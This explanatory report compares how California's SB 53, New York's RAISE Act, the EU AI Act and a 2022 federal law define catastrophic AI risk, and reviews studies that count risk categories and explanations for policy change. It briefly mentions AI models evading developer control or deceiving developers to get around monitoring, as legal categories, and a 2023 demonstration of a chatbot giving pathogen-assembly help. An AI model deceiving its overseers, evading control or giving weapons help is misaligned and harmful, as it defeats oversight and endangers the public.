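In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from AI. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

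The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

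- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

A risk counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53 only if it meets the law's criteria for both the size of the harm and how the harm is caused. A summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these criteria separately, so a reader could mistake them for alternatives. It also gives the casualty threshold as 50 or more, whereas the law says more than 50.

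The legislature excluded harm caused by information that people could easily find elsewhere and by lawful federal government activity. Property can be intangible, so it might include data, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count.

California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is absolute, so a model below it is outside these rules whatever it can do, whereas the EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption. California's definition of a foundation model is almost the same as the one the European Parliament proposed in 2023 and then gave up in the final negotiations.

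Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is hurt, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The theft of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury.

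The casualty threshold fell as the bill moved through the legislature. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version with a minimum of more than 100 people. A later analysis, from September 2025, gives the final figure of 50. There is no scientific reason to prefer either number, so legislators had to pick one between the toll of an ordinary accident and that of a national disaster.

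### New York copies California

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), this was a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a conflicting law from Congress would override both states' laws.

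Hochul wrote that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to replace most of it. The original text, published by the New York State Senate, defined which models it covered by training cost and number of operations. It also required, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, that harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which could have let a company argue that no catastrophe was probable.

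The New York State Senate's amended text uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, with the same numerical thresholds, routes to harm and exclusions. Governor Hochul signed it in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, so only California's version was in force in early December 2026.

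| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25, open to challenge | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Minimum harm | None | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same as California |
| Routes to harm | None fixed in the Act; four risks in the code | Three | The same three |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
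| In force | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

New York's main addition is a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Developers have 72 hours from when they have enough facts to believe that one has happened. Large developers must also register with a new state office and pay its costs.

### The federal act of 2022

Congress legislated on much larger disasters before any of these laws, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

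The act told the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, to assess threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies. AI falls under emerging technologies, and the assessment that the research organisation RAND completed in 2024 covered it. Senators had introduced the bill in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out.

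This law is one of the rare American statutes that define human extinction as a term. But Congress assigned the work to emergency planners and placed no duties on AI developers. A broad definition does little harm in a law of this kind because nobody is fined for misreading it.

### A grid attack and a hiring system

Suppose attackers use a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in a cyberattack that shuts down a regional power grid in winter. Thirty people die, and losses reach $1.5 billion. The statutes define risks that developers must assess in advance, so the question is whether a developer should have prepared for this kind of attack.

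In one version, a criminal gang asks the model to find flaws in the grid's software and write the attack code, then runs the attack itself. California's definition probably doesn't cover this. The losses are large enough, but people supervised the attack throughout, the model did what its user asked, and no CBRN weapon was involved. A lawyer could argue that the model evaded its developer's control because the gang got around its safeguards, but that would stretch the wording, since it was the gang that evaded them.

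In a second version, the gang gives an AI agent a target, and the agent plans and carries out the attack alone. The attack now meets California's definition, but only because of the financial losses, since 30 deaths are too few. Those losses count only if they are losses of property. Burnt-out transformers and spoiled food are property, but wages and sales lost during the blackout may not be. If only $800 million of the total was property damage, the attack would meet the definition only if at least 21 more people were seriously injured.

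The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered both versions. It included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage, even if the model only provided precise instructions for the attack. The AI Act could also cover both, since it applies whether a person or a model directs the attack. The difficulty in Europe would be showing that the attack depended on advanced capabilities. If the gang could have done the same with ordinary hacking tools, the risk would not be specific to advanced models.

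If a hiring system wrongly rejected two million applicants over several years, and they lost an average of $1,000 each in wages while looking for another job, the total would be $2 billion, more than the grid attack cost. California's definition would still exclude this loss, because lost wages are probably not property, the rejections are millions of separate decisions, and none of the three routes applies.

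The AI Act classifies the same system as high-risk, with duties that start in December 2027. The system could in principle also pose a systemic risk, since recital 110 mentions discrimination, but much simpler software can make the same mistakes.

| Definition | Gang uses the model as a tool | Agent acts alone | Hiring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | Yes, if advanced capabilities were needed | Yes, on the same condition | Possible, but hard to show |
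| AI Act, high-risk system | No | No | Yes, with duties from December 2027 |
| California and New York | Probably not | Yes, if property damage exceeds $1 billion | No |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Federal act of 2022, global catastrophic risk | No | No | No |

Researchers often set a much higher threshold for catastrophic risk than the states do. Chin describes it as widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global order. By that standard, even the autonomous attack would be a local disaster. A company using a state's definition and a researcher using Chin's could therefore mean very different things when they say that a model poses no catastrophic risk.

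### The dispute over thresholds

These laws use two kinds of numerical threshold. A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, and a harm threshold determines which disasters a company must plan for. People object to the two thresholds for different reasons.

The main argument for both definitions is that they settle questions that vaguer terms leave open. NIST's 2023 framework left "catastrophic" undefined, so each company could apply its own standard. SB 53 specifies which disasters a company has to consider, though people there may still disagree about how likely those disasters are.

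Another advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. California's legislators told the state's technology department to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider how early and how easily developers can tell that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones it covered. SB 53 has the same weakness, and its legislators acknowledged that smaller models might need their own law in future. Raman and colleagues add that there is no standard method for measuring compute, so two developers could count the same training run differently.

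One alternative is to set thresholds for risk itself, combining likelihood and impact. Raman and colleagues support this in principle but warn that estimates for rare disasters may span a very wide range. Suppose experts estimate that the yearly chance of an attack killing a million people is between one in 100,000 and one in 100. Expected deaths would then be between 10 and 10,000 a year. If the legal limit were 1,000, it would be unclear from this estimate whether the model exceeded it. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a safety margin for what nobody can yet measure.

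A stronger objection to the harm thresholds is that they miss damage that is slow or spread out. Raman and colleagues, who had made the same criticism of lists of capabilities, thought the most likely serious harm would come from the combined effect of many AI systems in important areas of life. Such harm may never produce a single incident with more than 50 casualties.

Even a crime on California's list can fall outside the state's definition of catastrophic risk. If an AI agent acting alone stole $20 from each of 100 million people, the thefts would total $2 billion, but a court might treat them as 100 million small incidents instead of one large one.

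This objection is stronger against the particular numbers legislators chose than against numbers in general. Legislators could also count the people a system affects in a year, whether or not anyone dies. The AI Act already does something similar when it treats a model's number of business users as a sign of its reach. Measurement is the harder problem, because a grid failure is obvious, but to count wrongful job rejections an investigator has to work out who should have been hired.

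How accurate a threshold needs to be also depends on what happens when a company crosses it. In California, the consequences are mostly paperwork, so a badly chosen threshold does little harm. A law that banned models above a threshold would need much better evidence for where the threshold was set.

### What the statutes show

These laws show which risks a majority of legislators were willing to address with penalties, and the penalties are for fairly modest failings. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for not publishing its plan, not following it, not reporting an incident or making misleading statements. The law has no separate penalty for causing a catastrophe, although a victim could still sue under other laws. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it.

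It is less clear from the texts how severe a disaster legislators feared. None of the three AI laws has a category for human extinction, but extinction would exceed a threshold of 50 deaths, so legislators had no need to name it. A developer's plan could satisfy the same definition by preparing only for an attack that kills 60 people.

A harm missing from one of these laws may be covered by another law. SB 53 does not deal with discrimination, but California's civil rights rules have specifically covered automated hiring since October 2025. New York City has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023.

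The AI Act exempts systems built only for defence, and California and New York exclude the federal government's lawful activity. The three laws have no other provision that covers military use. If a military AI system used lawfully by the United States killed thousands of people by mistake, it might not count as a catastrophic risk under any of them.

Politics also affects what legislators leave out. According to the California Assembly's September analysis, the technology lobby group TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. The final definition reflects both what its sponsors thought dangerous and what they could get past the industry and the governor.

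## What studies that count risk categories have found

Cath et al. and Roberts et al. compared a few documents by reading them closely. Other researchers have sorted larger collections into a fixed set of categories and counted the results, a method known as coding. Their counts help show whether the best-known documents are typical. The counts are snapshots, mostly of the years since 2020, and none measures how governments' risk categories have changed since 2016.

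### Eight government texts and 314 categories

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* has the most detailed scheme, based on eight government policies and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The government texts were the EU's AI Act and data protection law, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, and five Chinese regulations and standards. The researchers read every line themselves, recorded each risk named in the documents, and merged risks that differed only in wording. They avoided language models because these might invent results.

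They ended up with 314 detailed risks in four top-level groups:

| Group | Detailed risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 38 | Hacking, unsafe automation |
| Content safety | 79 | Harassment, child sexual abuse material |
| Societal | 52 | Political manipulation, economic harm |
| Legal and rights-related | 145 | Privacy violations, discrimination |

The last group is the largest partly because of how the researchers counted. They combined each kind of discriminatory act with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, which produced 60 risks. They did much the same for privacy and got 72. If they had counted discrimination and privacy once each, the total would have been 184.

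To compare governments, the researchers used a middle level of 45 categories. The EU and Chinese texts each covered 23 of these. For the American order they give two figures, 20 and 16, without explaining the difference. They also report that all three jurisdictions share seven categories, but then name ten:

| Found in | Categories |
|---|---|
| All three | Automated decisions, unsafe autonomous operation, advice in regulated fields such as medicine, unfair market practices, misrepresentation, violations of specific rights, privacy violations, sensitive data, discrimination, other crimes |
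| EU only | Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation |
| United States only | Displacing or disempowering workers |
| China only | Disrupting social order |

None of the ten shared categories is about weapons, and only unsafe autonomous operation comes close to loss of control. This may be partly because the researchers used companies' rules for customers and left out their frontier safety frameworks, which track dangers such as biological weapons. A company has little reason to mention a model escaping its developer in rules for customers.

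### Coding one sentence

The "United States only" category comes from a single sentence in Order 14110. In it, the White House listed six effects that AI use should not have: undermining rights, making jobs worse, surveilling workers excessively, weakening competition, creating new dangers to health and safety, and disrupting the labour force in harmful ways. The AIR researchers turned this sentence into four detailed risks to workers.

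A different scheme would give a different count. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a list of 24 risks, updated from the scheme in *The AI Risk Repository*. One of them covers both inequality and worse jobs, so a coder using that list would probably record one risk where the AIR researchers recorded four. A coder who counted only legal duties would record none, because the sentence states a principle and doesn't require anyone to do anything.

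The score also depends on how much text a coder reads. Elsewhere in the order, Biden told the Labor Department to write principles for employers, so a coder who scored the whole order would rate it higher on jobs than one who saw only this sentence.

Some schemes have no clear place for the largest risks. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores national policies on four kinds of risk: ethical, technical, societal and governance. Its examples of societal risk include job losses, inequality and the erosion of trust. A law that dealt only with AI-designed pathogens would score almost nothing unless it was counted as a technical safety measure.

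### A language model reads a thousand documents

The largest count uses AGORA, the archive of AI laws and policies run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) described a pilot that covered more than 950 AGORA documents. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the rest.

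By April 2026, the collection had grown to just over 1,000 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the documents most often covered security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. They least often covered the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

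*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for 684 U.S. federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. A model scored each document on each risk as "none" (no mention), "minimal" (a few sentences without specific measures) or "good" (clearly described measures, typically at least a paragraph long).

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents rated "good" |
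|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 |
| Unreliable performance | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Races between developers or states | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
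| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 |
| Several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1% | 1 |
| Welfare of AI systems | 0 | 0% | 0 |

More of these documents mention dangerous capabilities than unfair discrimination, so large-scale harm is no longer a marginal subject in Washington. Far fewer documents, only 38, mention loss of control, in which AI pursues its own goals. Even fewer mention jobs, which were a major topic of the White House's 2016 reports.

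### Problems with the MIT figures

The figure for governance failure, the second highest in the table, is unreliable. A document should count in this category only if it describes how oversight might fail, but the model tends to count documents that mention governance at all. According to a note on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model identifies this category too poorly to support the ranking.

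The count of 112 for weapons may be wrong for another reason. In an appendix, Hung and colleagues swap two definitions, printing the one for fraud under the weapons heading and the one for weapons and cyberattacks under the fraud heading. If this is only a printing error, it doesn't affect the count. If the model used the swapped definitions, the correct count for weapons would be the 160 recorded for fraud.

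Hung and colleagues also give every document equal weight. A single section of a flood-forecasting bill, which sets up a research fellowship and mentions AI as a possible topic, counts as much as a major executive order. AGORA also includes proposals that may never become law. Of the 684 documents, 415 mention national security, which helps explain why security ranks so high.

AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Only 20 percent of the documents on AI-assisted fraud mention finance, though experts surveyed in 2025 rated the industry extremely vulnerable to such fraud. But banks already have to follow many general fraud rules, so the low figure doesn't show that their customers lack protection.

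Neither the MIT team nor Hung and colleagues break their results down by year. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lets users sort documents by features such as legal status and the industries they cover, but its list of coded features does not include the year. Hung and colleagues' figures combine the last year of President Trump's first term, all of Biden's, and the first year of Trump's second. If attention to discrimination rose under Biden and then fell, their total would not show either change.

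The ranking of risks changed between editions of the MIT AI Risk Repository's mapping, but this may owe more to the method than to anything governments did. In the pilot, the three most-covered risks were governance failure, security and lack of transparency. Six months later, security came first and lack of transparency fifth. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) notes that the researchers had expanded their pipeline in the meantime. The collection had grown only slightly.

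### How the choice of documents changes the result

In 2026, an analyst posted a smaller comparison on a public web forum. It covered 21 prominent texts, including the AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and several AI companies' safety frameworks. The analyst scored each text on 29 risks:

- **0:** no mention
- **1:** a mention without specific measures
- **2:** specific requirements or recommendations
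- **3:** specific measures backed by enforcement

The average across all 609 scores was 0.64. Of the eight groups of risks, alignment and control had the highest average, at 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30.

Loss of control therefore ranked near the top in this comparison but near the bottom in Hung and colleagues' count. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of texts. Anthropic's safety framework, which was written to deal with dangerous models, scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act. Few of the bills in AGORA have that purpose.

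The analyst concluded that governance has enormous gaps, but the average is weak evidence for this. One person chose and scored the texts, and nobody would expect a single text to cover all 29 risks. If 21 governments each passed one excellent law on a different risk, the average would be very low even though 21 risks were well covered. Going from silence to a mention also raises the average as much as going from a recommendation to an enforceable rule.

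Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same government depending on which of its documents they choose. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and other public statements. They rated attention to safety as medium to high in Ethiopia's strategy but low in its leaders' statements. Across all these sources, governments mostly discussed near-term risks such as disinformation, privacy and bias, and said little about concentrated power or advanced AI.

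Early studies of ethics guidelines have the same limitation. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) reported that none of the guidelines it examined discussed existential threats. But at least one guideline then in circulation did, because the EU's expert group had included self-improving general AI in its draft three months earlier. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) coded 112 documents from 25 countries for 25 ethical topics and found meaningful differences between governments, companies and non-profits. A collection that gains more company documents each year could therefore appear to show a change in official thinking.

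### Mentions, dismissals and duties

A coder who records only whether a document mentions a risk would give the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 report, which mentioned extinction but set it aside, the same code as a law that required companies to prevent extinction. A scheme meant to measure changing attitudes needs a separate code for risks that drafters raised only to set them aside.

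The AIR researchers matched the EU texts to 23 risk categories when they included the non-binding recitals, but to only seven when they counted just the AI Act's mandatory requirements. The higher count is better evidence of what worried European lawmakers, and the lower count of what they were prepared to enforce.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) starts with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, identifies the sources of risk each one addresses, and uses the resulting list to test existing taxonomies. This method links each risk clearly to a rule, but it leaves out any risk that lawmakers discussed without regulating.

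### Whether coders agree

Two people can code the same paragraph differently, so researchers often have two coders work separately and then compare their answers. The simplest measure, the percentage of cases in which the coders agree, is misleading for rare risks. If each coder finds extinction risk mentioned in two of 100 documents, but never in the same ones, they agree on 96 percent of the documents even though they disagree about every document that either of them marked.

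A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement, then divides the result by the most that the coders could have improved on chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of American companies' annual filings, two coders agreed on 95.5 percent of cases for risks to reputation and 90 percent for legal risks. After correcting for chance, however, agreement was lower for reputation, with a kappa of 0.75 compared with 0.80 for legal risks. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 82 percent agreement on reputation, but only 50 percent on legal risks.

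Coding by language models needs the same checks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts separately coded 10 cases to provide a human baseline for comparing eight models. The same initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which covers laws and policies, states that systematic validation is still under way. Small differences between risks in that mapping therefore mean little.

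### What it would take to measure change since 2016

Measuring change since 2016 first requires an archive that goes back that far. AGORA is most complete from 2020, whereas Schiff and colleagues' collection runs from 2016 to mid-2019. Researchers can't combine the two sets of results directly, because one uses 25 ethical topics and the other 24 risks. They would have to recode all the original documents under one scheme, with the same coders or the same version of a language model throughout.

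Studies would need to count shares as well as totals, because governments now write far more about AI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that legislation and reports from the 2019–2020 U.S. Congress contained more than three times as many mentions of AI as those from the previous Congress. Suppose one of 10 documents mentioned weapons in 2016 and 20 of 200 did in 2026. The total would have risen twentyfold, but the share would still be 10 percent.

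Counts of risk categories can be compared fairly over time only if the mix of documents stays fairly constant. A fair study would compare committee reports with later committee reports and laws with later laws, since a shift from one type to the other changes the categories even if opinions stay the same. It would also have to count current risks that older documents described in different terms, as in the council's 2016 passage on AI-assisted cyberattacks.

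*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) shows that risk categories can be counted over time, though it studied Swedish newspapers rather than government taxonomies. Its coders sorted opinion articles into short-term risk, long-term risk and no risk, and tracked the totals before and after the release of ChatGPT. Articles about short-term risk increased most, while those about long-term risk rose more modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk.

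A similar study of governments would be least precise for the earliest months, because only three broad official reports on AI's risks appeared in the United States, Britain and the EU between October 2016 and February 2017. A risk mentioned in only one of them would appear in 33 percent of reports, and a single sentence about it in a second report would double that figure.

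## Why the list widened: competing explanations

Government drafters in 2016 and 2017 had heard that AI might cause a catastrophe but set the idea aside. By the end of 2023, officials in Washington, London and Brussels were including large-scale dangers in orders, assessments and draft laws. Five explanations for the change are common, and many of the people who offer them are investors, campaigners or officials with a stake in the answer. The explanations can be tested because each implies something different about when the new categories should appear, how drafters should word them, and which governments should adopt them.

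| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI became more capable, and tests began to show dangerous abilities | Soon after new test results | Specific abilities, such as help with pathogens | Similar everywhere, since the same models are available in many countries |
| ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 alarmed the public | Little before November 2022, then a rush | The worries that voters express | Wherever people use chatbots |
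| A funded network placed the idea in government | After advocates gain jobs and access | Specialist terms, such as "alignment" | Mainly Britain and the United States, where the network is based |
| Leading companies gained from a focus on future models | Once companies have products to protect | Future models, not products already on sale | Mainly the United States, home of most leading developers |
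| Weapons and cyber risks suited existing security agencies | When those agencies take up AI | Enemies, weapons and attacks | Countries with large security services |

### Tests of dangerous abilities

In 2023, the scientist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the instructions were accurate and even covered which raw materials to buy. Esvelt put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and his colleague Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, took them to a White House meeting on biological risks. Casagrande carried a dozen tubes in a small black box, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

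President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed that October, listed help with weapons first among three dangerous abilities and set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data. The demonstration may have influenced the order, but neither article shows that the meeting came first or that anyone changed a draft because of it. The demonstration was also a limited test, because Esvelt knew enough biology to recognise a correct answer and a beginner might not.

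This explanation does not fit the earliest documents well. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on AI warned about engineered pathogens, and British ministers mentioned the long-term risk of general AI, although nobody had yet shown that a chatbot could help with either. Britain also held its 2023 summit before its scientists knew what to measure. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) reports that Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed to the committee that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic AI risk.

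The American reversal of 2026 is better evidence. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump had begun his term by revoking Biden's order, but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) concluded that AI had crossed a threshold no administration could safely ignore. The same president and party were in power, and the order Trump signed in June dealt mainly with cyberattack, the ability Mythos had displayed.

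The Week's *AI* also mentions two other changes: new regulations abroad and the departure in March of David Sacks, the White House adviser who had argued for an industry-friendly policy. Cyberattack was already on the American list before Mythos, so the model helps to explain why officials acted on an existing category, but not how that category got on the list.

### ChatGPT and the open letters

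In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI summit on 7 June. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" at the time, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023).

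The British government's priorities changed quickly that year. The Lords committee's timeline begins in March with a taskforce to build the country's own AI capabilities. By September, ministers had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk. In November, they turned it into the AI Safety Institute and left promoting AI in public services to the department.

A public shock fits this sequence but cannot fully explain it. The British and American documents of 2021 predate ChatGPT, and senators introduced the bill that became the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act five months before ChatGPT came out. Even in 2023, Downing Street's statement about "existential threats" came six days before the extinction letter. ChatGPT's release can explain why a concern raised in one sentence near the end of a strategy became the subject of an international summit,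 but not why ministers had already included it.

The new categories also did not match what most worried the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people rated AI as much more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than a catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, concluded that messages about extinction had not mobilised the public for long. People responded more to the effects of AI on jobs, relationships and mental health. If ministers had simply followed voters' concerns in 2023, they would have expanded the sections on employment and misinformation.

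The letters probably influenced governments because of who signed them. A minister can more easily ignore a warning from a philosopher than one from the heads of the companies that build the technology. That would also help explain why the effect varied by country. People used chatbots in France and across Africa as well, yet France gave its 2025 summit a much broader agenda, and African governments mostly discussed near-term risks.

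### Advisers and funders in Washington

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) recounts in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that three of the fellows worked on AI or a related issue for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's main partners on AI legislation. A fourth had moved directly from OpenAI to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. A 1970 law permits such arrangements. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Washington towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

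Most of the dispute concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the non-profit that trains and places the fellows. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Open Philanthropy had been "hands-off", that Horizon took no policy positions, and that the fellows and their host offices decided what to work on. Horizon also turns down donors who want to use the fellowships to influence specific policies. Some fellows did work unrelated to extinction, such as auditing AI tools for equity or helping to run a federal programme of free Covid tests.

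The reply deals with instructions from donors but not with the possibility that the people who apply already share a funder's concerns. Open Philanthropy is a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of its members think AI could cause a catastrophe. But in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a source close to Horizon said that fellows held a wide range of views, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

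Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed. He called it a conflict of interest for them to help write laws in which their funder has a stake. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, so the concern was reasonable even without evidence that a fellow had changed a particular line.

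The most direct evidence of influence concerns the RAND Corporation, a research organisation whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", almost certainly Executive Order 14110. But he had reason to make his staff's work sound influential, and "informed" could mean anything from drafting the definition of a dangerous model to supplying a briefing that nobody used.

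The Senate record is equally hard to interpret. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records that Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer called that year for a policy framework based on how likely general AI was and how great its risks would be. Three of the four had employed Horizon fellows. But senators had heard Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testify in 2023 that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards "could be a threat to humanity as a whole". The four could have taken the idea from a public hearing as easily as from their own staff.

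### Advisers in London

Politico had published an article about Britain a month earlier, headlined *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. The Lords committee cited the article when reporting critics' complaint that a debate dominated by catastrophic risk distracted from copyright, bias and reliability.

The committee looked closely at Ian Hogarth, the technology investor ministers chose to lead the taskforce. He and his investment platform had invested in businesses directly connected with his new job. The department said he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. The peers wrote that there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy, but asked for more openness about how officials handle such conflicts. Hogarth told them that the national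 security problem was urgent and had to come before the opportunities.

In the summer of 2023, ministers also disbanded two advisory bodies with broader interests, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Meanwhile, the taskforce acquired a board of experts in AI research and national security. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the peers that the government had wanted more agility and was still interested in responsible innovation. McLean said the government's work had stayed balanced even though its public rhetoric had changed. The committee was unconvinced and concluded that attention had shifted "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". Its evidence shows that the government changed its advisers, but not whether the new advisers changed ministers' minds or ministers picked people who already agreed with them.

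### How well the network explanation fits

The wording of some documents supports this explanation. Britain's 2021 National AI Strategy mentions "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", a phrase that an official who had never read the specialist literature would be unlikely to use. The geography also fits, since most of the relevant institutes and donors are in Britain and the United States.

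The timing fits this explanation less well. Horizon's first fellows started in 2022, after the warnings of 2021. Advocates had been making the same arguments to both governments since at least 2016 without getting a category of their own. Defenders can answer that a memo from a colleague carries more weight than a public submission, or that the network includes older think tanks. The second answer is risky because if the network includes everyone who ever worked at a sympathetic institute, almost any document will seem to confirm its influence.

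In 2025, the Trump administration's Sacks publicly blamed Open Philanthropy's money for spreading fear of AI. The organisation replied in Fortune (2025) that concern about unprecedented risks was "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". The White House had no wish to please Open Philanthropy's network, yet it kept cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction on its list of AI risks, so those two categories had evidently acquired other supporters.

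### What companies stood to gain

Critics of the leading AI companies suspect two motives. One is to persuade governments to adopt costly rules that keep out smaller rivals. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Lords committee that speculative claims about risk must not create a "government-protected cartel". The other is to draw attention away from products already on sale. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accused incumbents of distracting policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks".

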